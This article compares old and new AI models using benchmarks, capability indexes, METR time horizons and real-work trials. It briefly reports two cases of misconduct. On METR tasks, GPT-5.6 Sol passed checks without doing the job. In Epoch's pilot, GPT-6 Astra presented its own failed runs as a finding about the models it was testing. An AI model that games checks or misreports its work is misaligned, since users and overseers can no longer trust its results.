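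A very low score might also mean that the old system needed more attempts. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, a researcher drew ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved in 32 runs and gave it 100 more attempts at each, but it solved none of them. Rerunning the problems an old system failed is an easy way to check whether it was unlucky or lacked the ability, and GPT-5 seems mostly to have lacked the ability.

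### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A system has to discover by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number people needed, so it does not measure the share of right answers or the odds of success.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider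 Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness.

Memory explains much of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

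OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made specially for a benchmark but considered it fair to use general settings available to every customer.

Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement for models released about two months apart, but the harness and effort settings accounted for about 40% of the reported gap. ARC Prize now lists results from both harnesses in a single column, so anyone who copies two numbers from it can repeat the mistake. Comparisons with a 2024 system carry the same risk, because its old score will usually come from a plainer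 harness.

### Tests that leak or break

Contamination tends to favour the newer system. A benchmark published in 2025 could not have been in o1's training data, but it may well have been in the data of a model trained in 2026. Keeping the tasks private reduces this risk but does not remove it, since a developer may have legitimate access to some of them. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and can see part of it.

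That partial access lets evaluators check for leakage by comparing a model's score on problems its developer could see with its score on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check found no clear sign of leakage, though with so few problems it could have missed a modest effect.

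Testers can also write fresh tasks after training has ended. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the original benchmark, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On a new version that used flaws from the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The recent flaws may simply be harder to exploit, so the models' familiarity with the older ones may not explain the whole drop. Astra's lead grew on the fresh tasks, which suggests that its advantage over Sol was real, but its perfect score on the original greatly overstated how well it would do on new flaws.

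SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty checks and exposure to the problems in training can ruin a test. It contains 500 faults from real software projects. The system writes a repair, and automatic checks decide whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully. The company had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. A system that repaired everything correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them produce the particular repair that a faulty check would accept.

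The benchmark's published scores are also easy to misread. Stanford HAI writes that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, but its chart shows scores as a percentage of a human baseline. The raw scores in the same report are lower, at 76.3% for GPT-5.1 and about 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025. Faulty checks lower the scores of both old and new systems, while leaked answers mostly raise those of newer ones. The difference between 2024 and 2026 scores is therefore poor evidence of how much better AI has become at programming.

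### New tests start where old systems fail

Benchmark designers want tasks that current systems cannot do, because those tasks can show future progress. While designing ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize studied the weaknesses of reasoning systems and removed tasks that simple brute-force search could solve. A near-zero score for a system of o1's generation therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks.

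A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an old system solves 700 of 1,000 tasks and a new one solves 900, including 680 of the old one's 700. If a designer keeps only the 300 tasks that the old system failed, the old system scores 0% and the new one 73%, compared with 70% and 90% on the full set. The selected test also leaves out the 20 tasks that only the old system solved, so it can wrongly suggest that the new system can do everything the old one could.

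Recent systems fail new tests too. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both were flagship models in the spring of 2026, so a score near zero for o1 would not distinguish it from systems released well over a year later. GPT-6 Astra now also scores low on a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 unsolved mathematical problems and the same budget of $300 for each, and Astra scored 3%.

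Hard benchmarks like these can now appear and saturate within two years. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 reached 95% a little over seventeen months after its launch, and scores on Tier 4 reached 97.6% after about fourteen. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, saturated in less than six months if one accepts the Provider Adapter result.

### Trying both on the work the old system was bought for

A user can avoid much of this by testing both systems on ordinary requests, chosen at random from the old system's past work. Picking only the requests that caused trouble would repeat the designers' selection. Whoever marks the answers should write down what counts as correct before seeing them, and should not know which system produced which.

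Suppose a travel agency uses o1 to turn customers' emails into booking forms, and compares it with a newer system on a sample of 200 old emails. Both systems get the same 170 forms right and the same 6 wrong. The new system alone is right on another 20, and o1 alone on the other 4. Overall, o1 makes 26 errors (87% correct) and the new system makes 10 (95% correct).

The comparison depends on the 24 emails on which only one system succeeded. If the two were equally good, each would win about 12 of them, with a standard error of about 2.4, so a split of 20 to 4 is very unlikely to be chance. The agency can conclude that the new system outperforms o1 on this job. It should still look at the four emails that only o1 handled correctly. If they all involve group bookings, for example, it may have a reason to keep o1 for those.

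Published benchmarks of professional work can help a user who has too few records for a test of this kind. Stanford HAI reports scores between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Scores in that range leave more room to tell systems apart than scores of 1% or 99%. The top fifteen models were as little as 3 points apart on these tests. An old system that scores a few points below that group may still be good enough for the job, regardless of its ARC-AGI-2 score.

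## Placing old and new models on one scale

When no single benchmark suits both an old system and a new one, models released in between can link two different benchmarks, because many of them have scores on both. Ho and colleagues used such overlaps to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI maintains a current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index leaves little doubt that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than o1. The estimated difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). This size is much less certain than the ranking because it depends on assumptions built into the scale.

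### How the method joins benchmarks

The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is low when a benchmark's tasks range from easy to very hard, and high when they are about equally hard, because a slightly better model can then solve most of them. The function σ turns any difference into a score between 0% and 100%, using the same S-shaped curve as Arena's formula for win rates.

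Suppose three models took two tests, each with a slope of 1. The old model took only the easy test and scored 50%. A middle model scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The new model took only the hard test and scored 73%. On this curve, going from 50% to 88% takes 2 units of capability, and so does going from 27% to 73%. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although they shared no test. The formula predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy test and the old one 5% on the hard test, so neither test alone could have measured the gap well.

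Real data are much patchier. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark, even after they left out every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A least-squares fit adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the reported ones, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself with consistent settings, but other scores came from outside sources that used varying harnesses. When a model had several results on one benchmark, the researchers used the highest. An old model's position may therefore reflect a better setup than most of its users had.

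The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is raised by the same number, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. To fix both, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Because the zero point is arbitrary, ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on their scale (2.65 against 1.60) but only 19% higher on the ECI (150 against 126.2).

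### What two years add to a test score

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, they gain 1.1 units in two years. The effect on a test score depends on where the old model started and how steep the benchmark is.

| Old model's score | New model's score if α = 1 | New model's score if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 21% |
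| 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 96% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.6% |

Every row describes the same gap in capability. The formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(α × 1.1), so the odds rise 3-fold if α = 1 and 27-fold if α = 3. The same gap can therefore make a two-year-old model look almost as good as a new one on one benchmark and hopeless on another.

Between o1-pro and Astra, the odds of solving a puzzle rose about 66-fold on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles and about 1,900-fold on the second. A single gap in capability could produce both figures if the second set's slope were 1.8 times the first's. But Astra may also be unusually good at the kind of puzzle in the second set, which a scale with one number per model cannot represent.

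### Two-year gaps on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks in the same way but uses numbers that are easier to read. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points and two years of average progress is about 26 points.

The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, with 90% intervals in brackets. Astra's score is the one Lee gives.

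| Older model | Newer model | Months apart | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025: 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 24½ | 18 |
| o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 166 | 24 | 29 |
| o1, December 2024: 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 166 | 20½ | 23 |
| Gemma 2 27B, June 2024: 122.4 (116.4–124.0) | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026: 142.4 (139.1–144.2) | 21 | 20 |

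Each of the first two rows compares the best model of one date with the best model two years later. The gap grew from 18 points to 29. At the extremes of the models' intervals, the first gap could be as small as 13 points or as large as 27. Claude Fable 5, the leader in August 2026, has a margin of about 3 points either way, and if Astra's is similar, the second gap is between 25 and 36 points. These ranges barely overlap, so the second gap is very probably larger on this scale.

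However, the starting date matters a lot. On 11 September 2024, the day before OpenAI released o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still led with a score of 130. Starting one day earlier would have made the second gap 36 points instead of 29. GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time, which makes the first gap look small. On Epoch AI's trend lines, which smooth out such variations, the gaps between the same dates are 22 and 28 points, so progress still looks faster in the second period, but by much less.

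Those lines also help compare the standing pair. For 3 September 2026, the line for reasoning models gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra was almost exactly on trend. For 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the same line gives about 168, 25 or 26 points above o1. That figure is the trend's prediction for a new leader on that date, not a measurement of GPT-6.2 Astra.

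Over the 21 months between the two similar-sized Gemma models, the top score among all models rose by almost 29 points, while Gemma's score rose by 20. Someone who can only run models of about 30 billion parameters at home therefore gained less than someone who always used the best model available. Still, Gemma 4 31B scores about the same as o1, which was the best model sixteen months earlier.

A model's score can also change between editions of the table, because new benchmarks and results alter the whole fit. In Epoch AI's earlier edition, with data up to December 2025, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.0, almost the same gap as in the later edition. Meta's Llama 3 70B, however, rose from 119.1 to 122.6 between the two editions. Models with close scores can even swap places, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it went from 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to slightly behind it. As with Arena's ratings,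 both scores in a comparison should come from the same edition wherever possible.

### Faster progress and shorter leads

Several analyses suggest that progress on the index sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the leading models' scores and found that they rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the date of the change is uncertain by many months. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled datasets, the two-line fit beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of them, depending on the criterion.

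Ho and colleagues found a similar change, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, also in April 2024. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no speed-up, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures of AI progress and found one in three: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, and a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. In all three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. There was no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The report notes that the three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers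 and developers can easily train models by trial and error. A translator or novelist who still uses a model from 2024 may therefore have missed less progress than the ECI suggests.

Models now lose the lead quickly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024. The typical leader held it for about seven weeks. o1 held it for just over three months, the second-longest run after GPT-4's.

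Losing the lead is weak evidence that a model is obsolete, because the new leader is often only slightly ahead. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by the same amount, which is far smaller than the margins of error. A business that switched models every time the leader changed would have done a lot of work for improvements that might not have been real.

### Comparing the scale with other evidence

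If the scale measures something useful, it should agree with evidence that did not go into it. Ho and colleagues compared it with 50% time horizons measured by the organisation METR. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes half the time. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest. Capability on the combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The combined scale is therefore a better guide to performance on long tasks than a typical benchmark.

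*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 4,605 benchmark scores to place 782 models on one scale in order to study prices. Across 69 models, the correlation between this scale and rank on LMArena, which is based on people's preferences, was −0.70. The sign is negative because the best model has rank 1. A value of −1 would mean that the two lists were in exactly the same order, so they broadly agree, but with many exceptions.

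Zhu's scale correlates much more strongly with the ECI, at 0.93 across 504 models, but this is weaker support than it seems because both scales draw on Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores. Zhu also ran a stricter check using the answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10, so a model's overall position is evidently almost no help in predicting whether it can solve one.

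Users' impressions match the scale's ranking of models better than the distances between them. Ho and colleagues report that their rankings broadly match people's experience, with GPT-5 above o3, for example. But they also acknowledge, in a passage Lewis (2026) highlights in *General capability*, that many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though the later step is about twice as large on the scale. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that scarce data on early models made those models' scores unreliable. Lewis thinks distances on the scale were never a reliable measure of how impressive a model is.

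A single number also doesn't show differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the repairs in SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham, whose 2025 analysis they cite, found that after general capability, the scores showed a second pattern of strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness". Two models with the same ECI score can therefore suit different jobs. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, and a programmer deciding whether to replace an old model should look at the software score first.

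### Why equal distances are an assumption

On the ECI, a rise from 130 to 140 is supposed to represent as much improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Lewis argues that the data do not establish this. He compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the designers defined the scale that way. In the ECI, the equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve.

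Suppose successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the curve, each step is one unit of capability. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the first step (23 points) would be about one and a half times as large as the second (15 points). Ho and colleagues tried both shapes. Lewis notes that the two fit the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

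Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since replacing one reasonable curve with another leaves the overall picture much the same. He is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. One test might get harder gradually, while another jumps in difficulty near the top. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, and the distances between them could be almost anything.

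The benchmarks also change with the models. Since 2024, many new tests have focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculated that benchmarks published since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He suggests that the new tests may have skewed the scale towards what the new models do best, making progress appear to speed up. METR's task set has a similar join between short and long tasks. If he is right, the speed-up in time horizons does not independently confirm the speed-up in the ECI.

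Lewis admits his evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be steeper, and the fitting method may have accounted for that correctly. WeirdML does not settle the matter either. Epoch AI suggests it showed no speed-up because its restrictive setup has not been a focus of recent training. Lewis points out that it is a single, less steep benchmark, so his explanation would also predict no speed-up. Giving models from both periods the same wide-ranging set of unpublished tasks would be a better test. Until someone runs it, it seems reasonable to believe progress was fast after 2024 but to be much less sure that it was twice as fast as before.

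### What happened when Zhu removed six benchmarks

Zhu directly tested how much the distances depend on a few old benchmarks. His scale connects older models to newer ones through ten "anchors", which are benchmarks with at least ten scores on each side of July 2024. He checked whether models from different years did better or worse on each anchor than their overall capability would predict. Six of the nine anchors with enough data failed this check. One possible reason is that newer models had seen the questions in training, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

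Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchor benchmarks. The 496 models he compared stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but his measure of how much more a model costs for each additional standard deviation of capability fell from 1.00 to 0.48. The relative distances between the models must have changed, because prices were the same in both calculations and stretching the whole scale uniformly would have stretched the standard deviation too.

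Random error could explain some of the fall, because capability estimates based on fewer anchors may be noisier, and noise weakens any relationship. But when Zhu used a method that corrects for this error, the figure still fell from 0.82 to 0.43. With the method he had chosen in advance, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.42, and the effect on his price index was too uncertain to establish. There is good evidence that the spacing changed, but the estimated size of the change depends on the statistical method.

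One of his results is more reassuring for comparisons across two years. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all the anchors and by 1.55 without the suspect ones. Removing those anchors seems to affect large average changes over time less than it affects the detailed spacing between models. But these averages cover hundreds of models, and the gap between any particular pair could have changed more.

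Zhu also found that the typical error in a model's position was about twice as large for models released in 2024 as for those released in 2026, mainly because testers had run the older models on fewer benchmarks. Much of the uncertainty in a two-year gap may therefore come from the older model, and running it on a few more benchmarks could reduce it.

### What ranks and distances can support

Astra's lead over o1 is about as secure as such a result can be. The top of o1's interval is 143.7, more than 20 points below Astra's score, and using a different curve or dropping a few benchmarks would not plausibly reverse the order. The index therefore supports the claim that Astra outperforms o1 across a broad mix of tests. Like any composite score, it cannot show that Astra is better on every test, and it leaves out price.

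Ranks are much weaker evidence when two scores are close. o1 is 0.3 points above Gemma 4 31B, and their intervals overlap almost completely. A hospital choosing between them to summarise discharge letters would learn nothing from that difference and have to test both on its own letters.

It is fair to call the gap between o1 and Astra large, since it is many times the margin of error. Saying that it equals the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that AI improved 60% more in one two-year period than in another, requires assuming that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Such statements may be true, but the benchmark scores alone cannot establish them.

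One way around this problem is to measure the gap between models in months instead of points, by finding when the frontier first reached a given model's level. This requires only the order of the models and their release dates. The frontier reached the level of Gemma 4 31B with o1 in December 2024 or, allowing for Gemma's margin of error, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 at the latest. Gemma 4 31B was between 12 and 16 months behind the frontier when Google released it in April 2026. Stretching or compressing the scale would not change that estimate as long as the models stayed in the same order.

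## Measuring the length and value of the work completed

METR's 50% time horizon comes closer than a benchmark score or index value to showing an employer how large a job a system can take on. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. It rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Yet when Claude Fable 5, a later model, attempted real freelance projects, judges accepted only 16% of its work.

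### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's 2026 task set contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays experienced professionals to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

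The AI system then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which here means getting the score without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so doubling a task's length from 5 to 10 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from 5 to 10 hours.

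The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%. If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In early 2025 the best system had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, as Ho (2025) noted in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The system's success rate at that length averages about 50%, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier task set. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives it the same kind of job every week might therefore see it always succeed or always fail.

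### Old and new systems on the same tasks

In January 2026 METR published these values for its enlarged task set:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min – 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |

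METR's announcement gives no value for o1, which came out in December 2024, between two and three months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Working backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the average pace since 2024 gives roughly 35 minutes for o1. The true value almost certainly falls between those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, roughly 20 times that of o1, a model about fourteen months older. This is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

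### What two years of doubling adds up to

If the time horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(730/d) over two years. METR's doubling time depends on the period it covers. The last column multiplies o1's estimated time horizon of 35 minutes by each factor.

| Basis | Doubling time | Two-year factor | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 13 | about 8 hours |
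| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 | about 28 hours |
| Often-quoted recent pace | 4 months | 64 | about 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 | about 175 hours |

The system in the first row could finish a day's work in half of its attempts, and the system in the last row could finish a month's work at the same rate. A factor of 13 looks too low for the two years after o1, because Opus 4.6 exceeded it within fourteen months. A factor of 300 is possible, but the January task set could not have confirmed it, because a horizon of 175 hours is far above the range in which METR trusts its measurements.

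Small errors in the doubling time also have large effects on the two-year growth factor. For the period since 2024, the older task set gave a doubling time of 109 days, which implies a two-year factor of about 100, a third of what the newer set gives. Some of the difference comes from fitting the trend to fewer models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably also differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

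Individual models show the same effect. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the older task set, and 59 times as long on the newer one. Both figures compare the same two models, released 21 months apart.

### Long tasks are scarce, and people's times vary

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated how long the other 26 take. If those estimates are consistently too high, the newest systems' measured horizons are too long. The horizons of 2024 systems would barely change because they depend mostly on short tasks, so the measured two-year gap would be too large.

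In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the human timings matter. People differ a lot in speed, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between them would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the ratios between their horizons. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would change those ratios.

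Shortening the doubling time by about 10%, from 89 days to 80, nearly doubles the two-year factor, from about 300 to about 560.

Growth in time horizons may also be a misleading measure of progress in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. He found that among tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4o to o1 falls within this easier range, so a comparison that starts from GPT-4o probably exaggerates the improvement in ability. A comparison that starts from o1 is less affected.

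Cheating is a separate problem that more tasks would not solve. METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The lower figure would put Sol about level with Opus 4.6, while the higher would be more than twenty times Opus 4.6's result. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer, because a program that passes its checks without doing the job is worthless to them.

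METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

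### Why a long horizon may not mean finished work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check, which most office work lacks. They also require no knowledge of the organisation, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would often be faster.

Ho used email to explain why this matters. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, and AI could already write a plausible one in 2025, but people still wrote their own. A good reply to a job enquiry may depend on a conversation last week or on whether the writer wants the job, and a longer time horizon does not give an AI that information.

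Length is also an imperfect guide to value. In a note for METR, one of the main authors behind its method finds it puzzling that the price of jobs in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of paid programming work, did not correlate with the models' success, since jobs that take longer usually pay more. The author also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. A better system may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to repair.

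*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. It uses records of OpenAI's own research work to estimate how often the company's agents complete tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate doubled from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. But the October agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR had estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete about half of tasks that take people around 12 hours.

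The writer Naam concludes from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. He seems right about the level of ability, at least if the chart is read as a forecast of office work, which METR itself advises against. The data are weaker evidence against the claim that systems are improving quickly. They are also OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed as its researchers learned what to delegate. Success in October also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

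### The Remote Labor Index

Tests built from paid work avoid some of these problems. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects where the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

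At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%, or two projects, according to Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* are considerably higher:

| System | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
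|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5 completed 19 times as many projects as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini completed only two. If Gemini had completed one more, the ratio would have fallen to about 13. The difference of 15 percentage points is more stable, though some of it comes from the stronger agent software that the Center gave the three newest models.

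None of these systems dates from 2024. o1, like nearly every other system available before 2026, would probably have completed almost none of the projects. For a client who needs a finished game or product design, the newest of these systems is clearly better than the old ones, but it still fails on five out of six projects.

Opus 4.6's results show why time horizons should not be treated as working hours. It completed half of METR's tasks at a length of about 12 hours, but only 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two tests cover different subjects, and many of the freelance projects require visual work, at which language models are much weaker than at programming. METR's figure might therefore be more useful to a software company, and the Remote Labor Index to a design studio.

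### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried using AI to do some of its employees' work. In a February 2026 trial, AI failed every task one of its researchers set. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to the institute's newsletter and website. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that OpenAI's browser agent transferred some of the text but had serious trouble with the footnotes. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of managing the whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

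A larger test followed in October, with 11 realistic tasks for six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI marked the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

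They count this as failure, since Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the conclusions, without checking the experiment itself, would have been misled. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, despite having many examples to follow.

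The newest models also fell short of the employee standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks in November. None of the six met the standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capability index.

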